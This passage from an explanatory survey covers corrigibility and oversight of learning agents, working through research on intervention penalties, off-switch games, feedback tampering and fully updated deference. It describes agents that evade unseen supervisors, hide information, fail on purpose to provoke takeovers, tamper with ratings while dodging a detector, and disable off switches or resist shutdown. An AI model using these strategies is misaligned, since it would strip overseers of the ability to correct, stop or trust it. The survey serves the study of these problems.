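How well the repair works depends on the prior policy. If that policy chooses at random, the repair doesn't change the agent. Pronovost and colleagues also tried a prior policy trained only to avoid interventions. It succeeded nearly half the time, and their method barely changed that rate because the policy contained no information beyond what the interventions already provided. When the supervisor watched only for sideways drift, some agents crashed because neither the stops nor the prior policy reliably ruled out crashing.

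Suppose the delivery robot's prior policy takes the long corridor 80 per cent of the time and each of the other options 10 per cent. With a very small ω, the repaired robot never uses the short corridor in view. It splits its trips eight to one between the long corridor and going unseen, so it goes unseen 11 per cent of the time instead of 50. But if the robot had learned from drivers who liked to slip through unseen, it would keep that habit, because the repair favours familiar behaviour and the penalty still gives the robot no reason to stay in view.

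### When stopping the agent ends the episode

A designer can also create a penalty by accident. A reinforcement-learning program normally records an emergency stop as a final state with no further reward, which is probably why Möhn's balancing carts learned to avoid interruptions.

Pronovost and colleagues tested this by setting the explicit penalty to zero. The agent should then have kept to its prior policy. Instead, the supervisor intervened less often and the agent's success rate collapsed, because every stop deprived it of the reward for later familiar actions. They recommend treating the stop as a break in the recording. Let e be 1 if the supervisor stopped the agent and 0 otherwise, let V(s′) be the value the agent assigns to the state it was about to reach, and let γ be the discount factor. They replace the usual learning target after a stop, −e, with −e + γ · V(s′), so the agent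 values the rest of the attempt as though it had continued.

This version removes the agent's loss from being stopped if the penalty is set to zero, and otherwise at least lets the designer decide how large that loss should be. A designer who skips this step may believe that an agent is indifferent to the stop button when training has taught it not to be.

### Small penalties with a cap

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, September 2026) uses the intervention penalty as a minor addition to a task reward. The method starts with a policy that a robot arm has learned from 20 demonstrations, freezes it and trains a second policy to add corrections to the arm's movements. A human operator takes over when the arm is about to fail, cause damage or get into a position it cannot recover from. The second policy then learns by imitating what the operator did and by receiving a penalty for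 the steps that led to the takeover.

The penalty for the step i places before the last one is

λ · ρⁱ

with λ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6, and it covers three steps. The last step before the takeover loses 0.05, the one before it 0.03 and the one before that 0.018, which makes 0.098 in total. The arm earns 10 for success and loses 2 for failure. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so that an arm in serious difficulty does not collect penalties that swamp the reward for success.

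At these settings, the cap hardly matters for keeping the penalties in proportion to the reward for success, because λ is already small. Even if every takeover counted, it would take more than a hundred of them to cancel out one success. The arm chooses seven actions a second, so a ten-second attempt has only 70 steps.

The cap changes the arm's incentives within an episode. The first two takeovers carry a total penalty of 0.196, and later ones carry none. An arm that could count takeovers would therefore have a small reason to avoid the first two and none to avoid later ones. But the arm's policy receives only camera images and readings of its own position, with no count of takeovers, so it will learn an average penalty for each situation. That average will be close to zero in situations where operators have usually taken over twice already, as may happen late in a long task. The arm then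 has less reason to avoid takeovers, whether by doing well or by evading the operator.

A weak penalty can also create the opposite problem, where an agent provokes takeovers. The rewards for success and failure differ by 12. If the arm gets credit for a success that the operator completes, it gains from any early takeover that raises its chance of success by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Beyond the cap, it gains from any improvement at all. Imitation counteracts this by training the arm to do what the operator did. Discounting also counteracts it if fumbling takes time. With γ = 0.97, a one-step delay just before success reduces the return by 0.3, three times the penalty for a takeover.

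The published results show no sign that the arm provoked its operator. On the easier of two peg-insertion tasks, the share of time under human control fell towards zero as the arm learned. The full method reached 100 per cent success on that task after eight minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92 per cent after half an hour and still needed frequent help. Without imitation, it reached only 20 per cent. These comparisons cover a single task, but they suggest that a small penalty can speed up learning when other signals guide the agent.

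A reward for success also rules out the lander's solution, because an arm that avoids the task earns nothing and eventually counts as having failed. However, it does not give the arm an incentive to work in the operator's view. If the operator sometimes looked away, the arm would lose slightly less by making risky movements then. Only the reward for finishing the task could deter it, and only if that reward fell when the arm caused damage the operator would otherwise have prevented.

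## Silence, timing and influence over when people intervene

A robot that is penalized for each stop has a reason to go where nobody will stop it. If the designer also counts the absence of a stop as approval, the robot can also receive approval there. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, note that a designer can interpret a lack of intervention as an endorsement of what the robot did. That interpretation is safe only if someone was watching and would have intervened if they disapproved.

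### Silence as approval

Suppose the delivery robot's learning rule values the short corridor at 10 unless somebody stops the robot there. After a stop, the robot takes the long corridor and gets 3, as before. At p = 0.5, the supervisor stops it on half of the trips she can see.

| Short corridor at p = 0.5 | Reward the robot expects | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 10 | 0 |
| In view | 6.5 | 5.5 |

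The robot therefore travels out of the supervisor's view, where it overestimates its reward by 10. In view, it overestimates by only 1, because it misreads silence only on the 5 per cent of trips where the residents mind and the supervisor fails to act. More experience does not correct the error, because the supervisor never stops an unseen trip, and this seems to confirm the value of 10.

A Bayesian learner that models who can see it avoids this error. When a trip is visible, the probability of silence is 0.9 if the residents do not mind and 0.1 if they do, so one quiet trip raises p from 0.5 to 0.9. When a trip is unseen, silence is certain either way, so p stays at 0.5. If the supervisor looks at her screen only half the time, a quiet trip raises p to 0.63. But a Bayesian learner that wrongly believes somebody is always watching becomes confident without evidence, with p reaching 0.9 after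 one unseen trip and 0.99 after two. It has no reason to seek out the unseen route, because it does not know that the route is unseen.

Even an attentive supervisor's silence depends on what she expects of the robot. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, 60 people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes, and could grab the arm and guide it at any time. For half of them, the arm's own plan would have succeeded in 75 per cent of trials, and for the other half in 25 per cent. People corrected the competent arm earlier, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and correct it later. When the arm moved in a way that made its target clear, people stepped in with 16 per cent of its path still to go, compared with 4 per cent for the incompetent arm. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of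 the doubt.

They also advise designers to trust silence less when a robot is competent. Failures made up 7.1 per cent of the competent arm's uncorrected trials and 4.1 per cent of the incompetent arm's. But they also report that people let 2.8 per cent of the competent arm's failures pass and 11.3 per cent of the incompetent arm's. Since the plans contained 16 failures for the competent arm and 48 for the incompetent one, failures should have made up about 1 per cent of the competent arm's uncorrected trials and about 26 per cent of the incompetent arm's, which is hard to reconcile with the first pair of figures. The study is therefore better evidence that a robot's record affects what silence means than that competence makes silence less trustworthy.

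### What the timing of a correction adds

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested whether a robot could use the timing of a person's corrections to work out what that person wants. For example, a supervisor who grabs a robot as soon as it turns left probably objects to the turn, while one who waits until it is about to drop something may not object to the route.

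They used recordings of 120 people supervising an arm in the same shape-placing task, with 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections. They first trained a neural network to predict how likely a person was to have stepped in by each moment. Its inputs were seven features of the arm's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the correct hole. They then ran the prediction backwards to infer the goal:

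P(goal | time, path) ∝ P(time | goal, path)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the formula assumes every goal is equally likely at the start. If people who want the shape in the red hole usually step in when the arm veers away from it, a correction at that moment raises the probability that the red hole is the goal.

A second model inferred the goal from where the person gripped the arm and which way they first pushed it. The researchers raised the timing model's probability to the power 0.8 and the grip-and-push model's to the power 0.2, then multiplied the two. For corrections that began within the first 90 per cent of the path, this combination located the goal better than either model alone. With corrections from the last tenth included, the grip-and-push model did better on its own. Timing also added nothing when the method used the point where the person let go, because people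 usually let go close to the goal.

So timing is most useful in the first moments of a fairly early correction, when a robot could start helping before the person has finished pushing. The researchers chose the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 by comparing results on the same recordings, which may make the combination look slightly better than it is. No robot has yet acted on these inferences.

The formula also treats the arm's path as unrelated to the goal the method infers. That was true in the recordings, because the researchers had planned the paths in advance. An online learner chooses its own path, and that path affects when people step in.

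Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor always stops it in the short corridor, and her objection is equally likely to be strong or mild. If the robot heads straight for the corridor, she stops it early 80 per cent of the time when her objection is strong and 20 per cent when it is mild. If the robot dawdles at the junction so that nobody can tell where it is going, she always stops it late. A late stop after a direct approach means her objection is 80 per cent likely to be mild, but after dawdling, strong and mild objections remain equally likely.

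A Bayesian learner with the right likelihood model takes this into account and prefers the direct approach because it learns more that way. But a learner that always treats a late stop as a sign of a mild objection assigns a mild objection a probability of 80 per cent whenever it dawdles. When it takes the direct approach, its estimate is 80 per cent half the time and 20 per cent the other half, an average of 50 per cent. Its learning process is therefore riggable, because it can predictably raise its estimate by dawdling.

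It is unclear how easily a robot could delay people in this way. In the 2025 experiment, some participants watched an arm that first moved towards holes it did not plan to use, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence either way on whether clearer motion brings earlier corrections. The arm's record did affect timing, by about one second in fourteen. However, the researchers treated every correction as independent although each person gave many, so the statistical support for that difference is weaker than it looks.

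### When an assistant hides information to help

Supervisors act on what they can see, so an agent can influence their corrections by changing what they see. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant may hide information from its user even when the two share the same goal.

Their model extends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where only the person knows the shared reward function, to situations that neither the person nor the assistant can fully observe. An action *interferes with observations* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by blurring it or leaving things out, without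 knowing the true state of the world.

An assistant that knows nothing beyond what the person sees never needs to interfere with what they see. For example, suppose an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not, or do nothing, worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average rises to 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on and lets the person see when it has failed.

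The result changes when the assistant knows something the person doesn't. In another example, the person has asked for a list of software versions and will install one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, and it can only remove entries from the list. It does best to remove the incompatible ones.

Each removal, considered alone, takes information away, but a person who knows the assistant's rule can tell from the shorter list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. This result extends to a team of two Good's theorem that a decision-maker can never expect to do worse by using free evidence. They also prove that the assistant never needs to remove entries if it can send messages freely, although they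 expect messages to take up real people's time and cause misunderstandings.

People do not always respond in the best way, which gives an assistant two more reasons to interfere. One is to learn their preferences. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers and cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones. Both machines are ordinary, so the choice reveals nothing about this preference. The assistant could mislabel one as a graphics machine, see which the person picks, and use what it learns when it later chooses for them. Asking would also work, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant with so many decisions to make that constant questions would be a burden.

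The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If the person follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the summary leads to an average reward of 3.93 and the manual to 3.86. This is because a person with the manual knows when the better setting is worth only 1, and in that case picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time.

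Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long document. But the formula has no term for length. The whole difference comes from its assumption that people choose more carelessly when less is at stake. Data on real people would be needed to tell whether hiding the stakes would help them.

Mistaken stops gave the corridor robot a similar reason to go unseen when it was 95 per cent confident of the residents' approval.

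In one simulation, a person chose one of five products, each with two attributes. The person saw one attribute of every product, while the assistant saw the other attribute of some products and could hide products from the person. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant it made the choice itself. When the person was more reliable, the assistant did best by hiding fewer, because hiding a product also discarded what the person knew about it. When the assistant knew nothing about the products, each one it hid lowered the average reward.

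All these assistants have the right goal. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. But the supervisor of a learning agent seldom knows its policy, and an agent with the wrong goal could shorten a log to hide its mistakes, while a helpful one would do so to save time. To help supervisors tell the difference, Emmons and colleagues suggest systems that disclose when they filter information and let users turn the filter off.

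### Earning trust and failing on purpose

Trust also affects when people intervene, and a robot can take this into account when planning. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a planner for a robot arm that clears a table with a person's help. Whenever the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves.

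| | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Arm fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues' planner for a robot arm estimates a person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. They used data from 222 people to model how the arm's successes and failures change trust, and how trust affects whether people step in. When the arm is reliable, the planner moves bottles first and reaches for a glass only once it estimates that trust is high enough. In tests with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real arm, people stepped in less often than they did with an arm that went for the glass first. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) also describes a planner in which performance affects trust and trust affects takeovers.

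When the arm is likely to drop the glass, the planner instead has it fail with the bottles on purpose, so that an overly trusting person will take over at the glass. If the arm would succeed with the glass only a quarter of the time, letting it try has an expected value of 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 9 = −6. Dropping a bottle it could have carried loses 1, so the drop is worthwhile if it makes a takeover at the glass at least 17 percentage points more likely.

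The person benefits from this provoked takeover, but only because the rewards are set correctly. If the designer forgot that broken glass is bad and set its reward to 0 instead of −9, the arm would always prefer to try for itself, and would use the bottles to build trust so that nobody stopped it from breaking the glass.

The arm's incentive to provoke a takeover also depends on whether it is rewarded for the person's work. With the rewards in the table, dropping a bottle to guarantee a takeover increases the arm's expected reward only if its chance of success with the glass is below 67 per cent. If the designer also gives the arm a reward of 3 when the person carries the glass, the threshold rises to 92 per cent. The arm would then fake a failure so that the person takes over work the arm could usually have done itself.

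Dropping a bottle also gives the person a false impression of how well the arm handles bottles. Chen and colleagues use this approach partly because their arm cannot speak. If it could warn people about the glass, it would have less need to drop a bottle. Similarly, the assistant with the software list would have no need to remove entries if it could explain which ones work.

A robot that provokes takeovers needs a good model of how its supervisor reacts to failure. Chen and colleagues' planner relies on failures to make people step in more, while Wang and colleagues suggest that designers consider occasional deliberate, low-stakes mistakes to reduce needless corrections. They could both be right, because people can wait and see when the risk is a harmless misplaced shape, but must step in before a wine glass breaks. A robot that used the wrong model would shift its supervisor's behavior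 in the opposite direction from the one intended.

### Asking about one action while taking another

The agents discussed so far learn from feedback on what they have just done, which gives them a reason to choose actions that distort it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the feedback from the action the agent takes. A supervisor rates actions by how good she thinks their overall consequences would be, and the agent picks the action it expects her to rate highest, without planning for later ratings.

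At each step, the agent draws two actions from its policy π independently. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. It then receives a rating d, which a may have corrupted, and adjusts the parameters θ of its policy:

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here, s is the current state and α sets the step size. The last factor is the direction of change that makes k more likely, so a higher rating pushes the policy more strongly towards the action the agent asked about.

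Suppose d is the supervisor's true rating of k plus an error c, and c depends on the action taken but not on the question. The error then adds E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] to the expected change in θ. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities sum to one, so the pushes towards different queries cancel out. On average, the agent therefore learns as it would from the true ratings.

For example, suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. An agent that always asks about the action it takes receives 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering. An agent that takes each action half the time, and chooses which action to ask about independently, receives average ratings of 6 for honesty and 5 for tampering. The honest action keeps the higher average because tampering raises both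 averages by 5.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. In the table, tampering means the feedback was off by more than 10 at some point in an episode.

| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
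| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot alter, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from switching to approval. These agents do not plan for later ratings, so they never seek out the blocks. Without decoupling, though, they still tamper when their route takes them past a block. Decoupling cuts the remaining tampering by half or more. The best version tampers no more often than an agent that gains nothing from tampering and presumably just bumps into the blocks.

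The detector was a neural network whose output penalised the agent and could end the episode. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. An agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46 per cent of the time. Wong and colleagues found the same problem with monitors in language models.

The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiments do not show whether people could provide ratings of the same quality. Most results are also averages over only two training runs.

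### A tampering incentive from confounding

Decoupling can fail even when the agent's question has no effect on the error in the answer. Uesato and colleagues show this by applying a version of Q-learning that estimates the supervisor's ratings to the honest and tampering actions from the example above. With a plain update rule, the learner's estimate was higher for tampering than for the honest action at almost every step.

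The cause is *confounding*, in which a third factor influences two others and makes them appear related. Here the third factor is the agent's changing policy. The question and the action are independent at any given moment but not over the whole of training, because when the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Questions about tampering therefore tend to arrive when ratings are inflated.

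Suppose training consists of two equally long periods, and the policy chooses to tamper 90 per cent of the time in the first and 10 per cent in the second.

| Average rating when the agent asks about | Period with 90% tampering | Period with 10% tampering | All answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest action | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| The tampering action | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

The honest action scores 1 more than tampering in each period, but its overall average is far lower because most questions about it come in the period when ratings are low. A learner that averages all the answers it receives will therefore prefer to tamper.

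The remedy is to make the step after each question inversely proportional to the policy's probability of asking it. This gives both periods equal weight, and the averages become 6 and 5. The policy-gradient version doesn't need this correction because its formula already takes larger steps for unlikely questions.

Over 100 runs with random starting estimates, the corrected Q-learner favoured the honest action at least 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs. The learner without the correction did so in 15 runs, and the learner without decoupling did so in none. The uncorrected learner often came to favour the honest action if its starting estimates made tampering rare.

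To catch this problem, a designer has to examine how the learning rule uses the data, not only whether a question can influence its own answer. The same is true of the actor–critic system that Everitt and colleagues describe.

### Persuasion, blocked answers and stops

The proofs assume that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, whatever the agent asks. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. An action may instead raise ratings only when the agent asks about that action, as when a robot convinces its supervisor that unseen trips are a good idea.

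Suppose the tampering action adds 10 only to questions about tampering. If the policy chooses it with probability q, questions about tampering earn 10q on average, while honesty earns 1. Honesty earns more only while q is below 0.1, which fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough. A policy that starts above that threshold will shift gradually towards persuasion.

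Tampering can also destroy feedback: if an action replaces every rating with the same number, the agent learns nothing from the ratings, however it chooses its questions. Decoupling only removes the gain from tampering, so an agent has no reason to protect the feedback from accidental damage unless the supervisor's ratings reward it for doing so.

The method is also demanding for the supervisor, who has to judge the long-run effects of actions that the agent may never take, without first seeing how they turn out.

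A stop does not fit this scheme, because it always concerns the action the robot is carrying out. But ratings can cover actions a stop would miss. If the delivery robot asks about taking a route where it cannot be seen while it is still travelling in full view, its supervisor can object without catching it on that route. She can do so only if the list of possible questions includes the unseen route and describes it in a way she would recognise.

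## Acting before the correction arrives

A robot that asks about a hidden route while still in full view gives its supervisor a chance to object, but her objection helps only if the robot waits for it. Whether the robot has a reason to wait depends on how much her answer is worth to it and how much it loses by waiting.

### Anticipating a correction and racing it

An agent can act before a correction arrives in two ways. It *anticipates* the correction if it does what its supervisor would have asked before she asks. For example, a delivery robot that she has twice told to slow down outside a nursery might slow down by itself on the third trip. The agent *races* the correction if it acts so early, or so irreversibly, that her decision no longer matters, as the robot would if it hurried past the nursery before she got to her screen. Anticipation is an innocent way to receive fewer corrections,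 so only racing counts as pre-empting.

In both cases, the record contains no correction. The difference is whether the supervisor can still change the outcome if she disagrees. If the robot slows down needlessly, she can tell it to speed up, but once it has passed the nursery, a correction comes too late.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent is anticipating a person's decision or pre-empting it. Suppose a program orders supplies for an office, and its owner reviews the order every Monday at nine. One Monday a discount ends at eight, so the program places the order at six, and nobody can cancel it. The program estimates a 95 per cent chance that she would approve. If she would have, it has anticipated her decision, but if not, her refusal comes too late. The program can't tell which is true when it places the order, and its action and its reason are the same in both cases.

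Because of the discount, the program would order at six even if her reply had no effect on its score, so bypassing her is a side effect. If there were no discount and the program ordered at six only because she might refuse at nine, bypassing her would be the purpose. But she loses her veto in both cases, and we still need to know when that loss is worth accepting.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, reduces this choice to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants what is best for her, and has three options:

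- It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her what it intends to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

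The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. A rational person lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then gives the robot U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so neither alternative can do better. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. This is the value-of-information argument again. It holds here even though the robot has to obey, because a person who never errs never stops a good action.

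The robot can gain by waiting only if it treats her decision as evidence about U. If it regards the off switch as a random hazard, like lightning, the value of waiting is a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose a robot is clearing a flat and finds a box of old letters. Throwing it out is worth 10 if the owner wants it gone and −10 if she wants to keep it. The robot assigns probability p to her wanting it gone. If it asks, she gives the wrong answer with probability ε because she is only half listening. Throwing out the box at once is worth 20p − 10, while asking is worth

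10 · p · (1 − ε) − 10 · (1 − p) · ε = 10 · (p − ε)

Asking is better than acting when p is below 1 − ε, and better than leaving the box alone when p is above ε. If the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot therefore asks when her answer is more reliable than its own best guess.

| Probability that she wants the box gone | Throw it out at once | Leave it | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs one time in ten |
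|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the owner doesn't want the letters (p = 0.95) and she errs one time in ten, asking her would save letters she wants in 4.5 per cent of cases and needlessly keep letters she doesn't want in 9.5 per cent, so the robot does better to throw out the box without asking. A robot that is certain of what she wants is indifferent to asking if she never errs, and prefers not to ask if she ever does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any action.

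They also study a noisily rational person, whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her probability of approving rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

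Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turn this into a simple threshold. With β measuring her reliability as in the Boltzmann formula, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

|μ| ≤ β · σ² / 2

Both papers define β inversely, as a measure of irrationality. With β and σ equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5. An action with an expected value of 0.48 falls just below it, so waiting is slightly better, at 0.49. If β were 0.5, the threshold would be 0.25 and the robot would act without asking.

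Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine need not always wait for human correction. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well the car is doing it.

A designer could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In calculations of this effect, the robot becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

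### The price of waiting

A robot loses nothing by waiting in the off-switch game, but a real robot loses time. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor has left her screen. The robot can wait for her to return and then take the short corridor in view, which is worth 1.7 + 7.6p before subtracting the loss from the delay. It can also set out at once by either corridor. The table shows the largest loss it would accept to wait for her.

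| Probability that the residents do not mind | Most the robot would give up to wait | If waiting costs more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | Takes the long corridor |
| 0.7 | 3.02 | Takes either corridor |
| 0.8 | 1.78 | Takes the short corridor |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | Takes the short corridor |
| 0.95 | −0.08 | Takes the short corridor, even if waiting is free |

If each minute of delay lowers the robot's reward by 0.1, the robot would wait up to 30 minutes at p = 0.7 but only about five at p = 0.9. Leaving early does no harm at p = 0.5, because the robot then takes the long corridor. At p = 0.9, leaving without waiting for the supervisor raises the chance of disturbing residents who mind from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. The robot still leaves because it expects the delay to lower its reward by more than the disturbance it would prevent.

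In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) argue that feedback burdens both sides, because the person has to listen and think while the robot stands idle. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless, so the best robot will sometimes act without asking. It may still stop when somebody tells it to, and Freedman and Gleave leave open whether such a robot should count as accepting correction.

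They also describe a trade-off between asking fewer questions and getting better answers. People make more mistakes when they judge long plans, which gives the robot more reason to disregard their judgments. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then it would have to ask far more often. A commenter adds that small steps are not always easier to judge, since nobody can assess a single bit sent over the internet.

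A robot can resist being switched off if the game has many rounds, even when giving feedback is no burden to the person. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes one, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot concludes that this action is worse than doing nothing, but it would rather stay on and propose the other in the next round. Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without switching off the robot. If she still chooses to switch it off, the robot can infer that no available action is worth taking. This works as long as she chooses correctly among the three answers.

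A small penalty for communicating can have the same effect as a large one when a robot is already certain what the person wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) penalise the robot for each message. A robot with this certainty learns nothing by deferring to the person but still incurs the penalty for the extra message, so it always disables the off switch, even if she is perfectly rational. Without the penalty, it would be indifferent between deferring and disabling the switch. They advise anyone who values the off switch not to penalise the robot for communicating.

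Oversight also takes up the supervisor's attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and a person who chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the person. These conditions require a Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own behaviour. An agent that gains from acting alone in ways that harm people does not meet them, so a designer would have to establish that the agent's and the person's interests agree in this way before relying on the theorem.

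### An agent that has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information about U might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

The box of letters shows why. At p = 0.5, asking an owner who errs one time in ten is worth 4. Suppose the robot could instead learn for certain what she wants by reading her diary, which lowers the payoff by c. This is worth 5 − c if the robot first makes sure she cannot stop it, but only 4.5 − c if she still can, because she might stop it by mistake. Reading the diary and making sure she cannot intervene is therefore better than asking if c is below 1.

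Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment group, takes this further in an objection called the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and records an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

Suppose a system tries to learn what people want, but its method of learning is so flawed that even with all the evidence it would settle on a goal they reject. When people notice something is wrong and try to switch it off, the system takes this as evidence that its current guess is wrong. It could let them, since they know more about the goal than it does. But it can foresee that once it has collected the remaining evidence, their decisions will teach it nothing more and it will have no reason to defer to them. By its own standards,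 it would therefore do better to refuse, collect that evidence and then pursue the goal the evidence supports.

The post illustrates this with a system that wrongly believes people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. The system is unsure only about the colour, so it asks about that and goes ahead once it has the answer.

Russell replies that such a system is certain of something false, which can happen only if its designers gave the truth a prior probability of zero. With a broad enough prior, it would remain cautious and keep asking while there was more to learn. If its final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9 per cent of the possible value, they would probably be far better off than without the system. He also questions whether it is safe for the system to refuse to switch off and keep observing. It might be blocking train tracks, so it would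 still have reason to ask whether it may continue.

Yudkowsky answers that a system stops gathering evidence when it expects that more would not be worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. It then acts on an average of the goals it still considers possible. He believes this average would be far from what people value under every learning rule anyone can currently write down. A system with a perfect rule would never need correcting, but the rule would still not make it accept correction.

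A person's actions can leave a learner uncertain about her goal even when she makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is among the best under either of two goals. Suppose it is the only best action under her true goal, but is tied for best with one other action under the other goal. A learner that starts out 50 per cent confident of the true goal becomes 67 per cent confident after seeing her take it. More choices of this kind would raise its confidence further, but watching her would not help if both goals always recommended the same actions.

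According to the post, the main question is whether the system could end up with a wrong model of people's goals that nobody can correct. Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent describes the result people would get, but designers can check only how well a learned goal fits the cases they have examined. Milli and colleagues' simulations of robots with missing features show how a learner can explain away orders that contradict its model. The objection shows that deference based on uncertainty ends when the useful evidence runs out, whether the system has learned the right goal or a wrong one, but it does not prove that learning will go wrong.

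### An error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of such an error, in which an agent treats a person's orders as evidence. The agent can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. But one time in ten, a programming mistake reverses a sign and the agent calculates its value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

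The faulty agent chooses the risky action whatever the person says, because the action appears to be worth more than 1 for both values of θ. In 5 per cent of cases, the mistake occurs and θ = 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person can expect to lose overall whatever orders she gives.

Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help. The faulty agent treats the order as evidence about θ, but it prefers to continue whichever value θ has. The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent has correct beliefs about reward, so it does not apply here.

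Carey then tries several repairs. If the designer hard-codes the agent to obey a shutdown order, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent ignores her. The average is then 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the place where it would receive the order, the faulty version does so and the expected loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes the agent comply, but the working version then shuts down as well, so the system achieves nothing.

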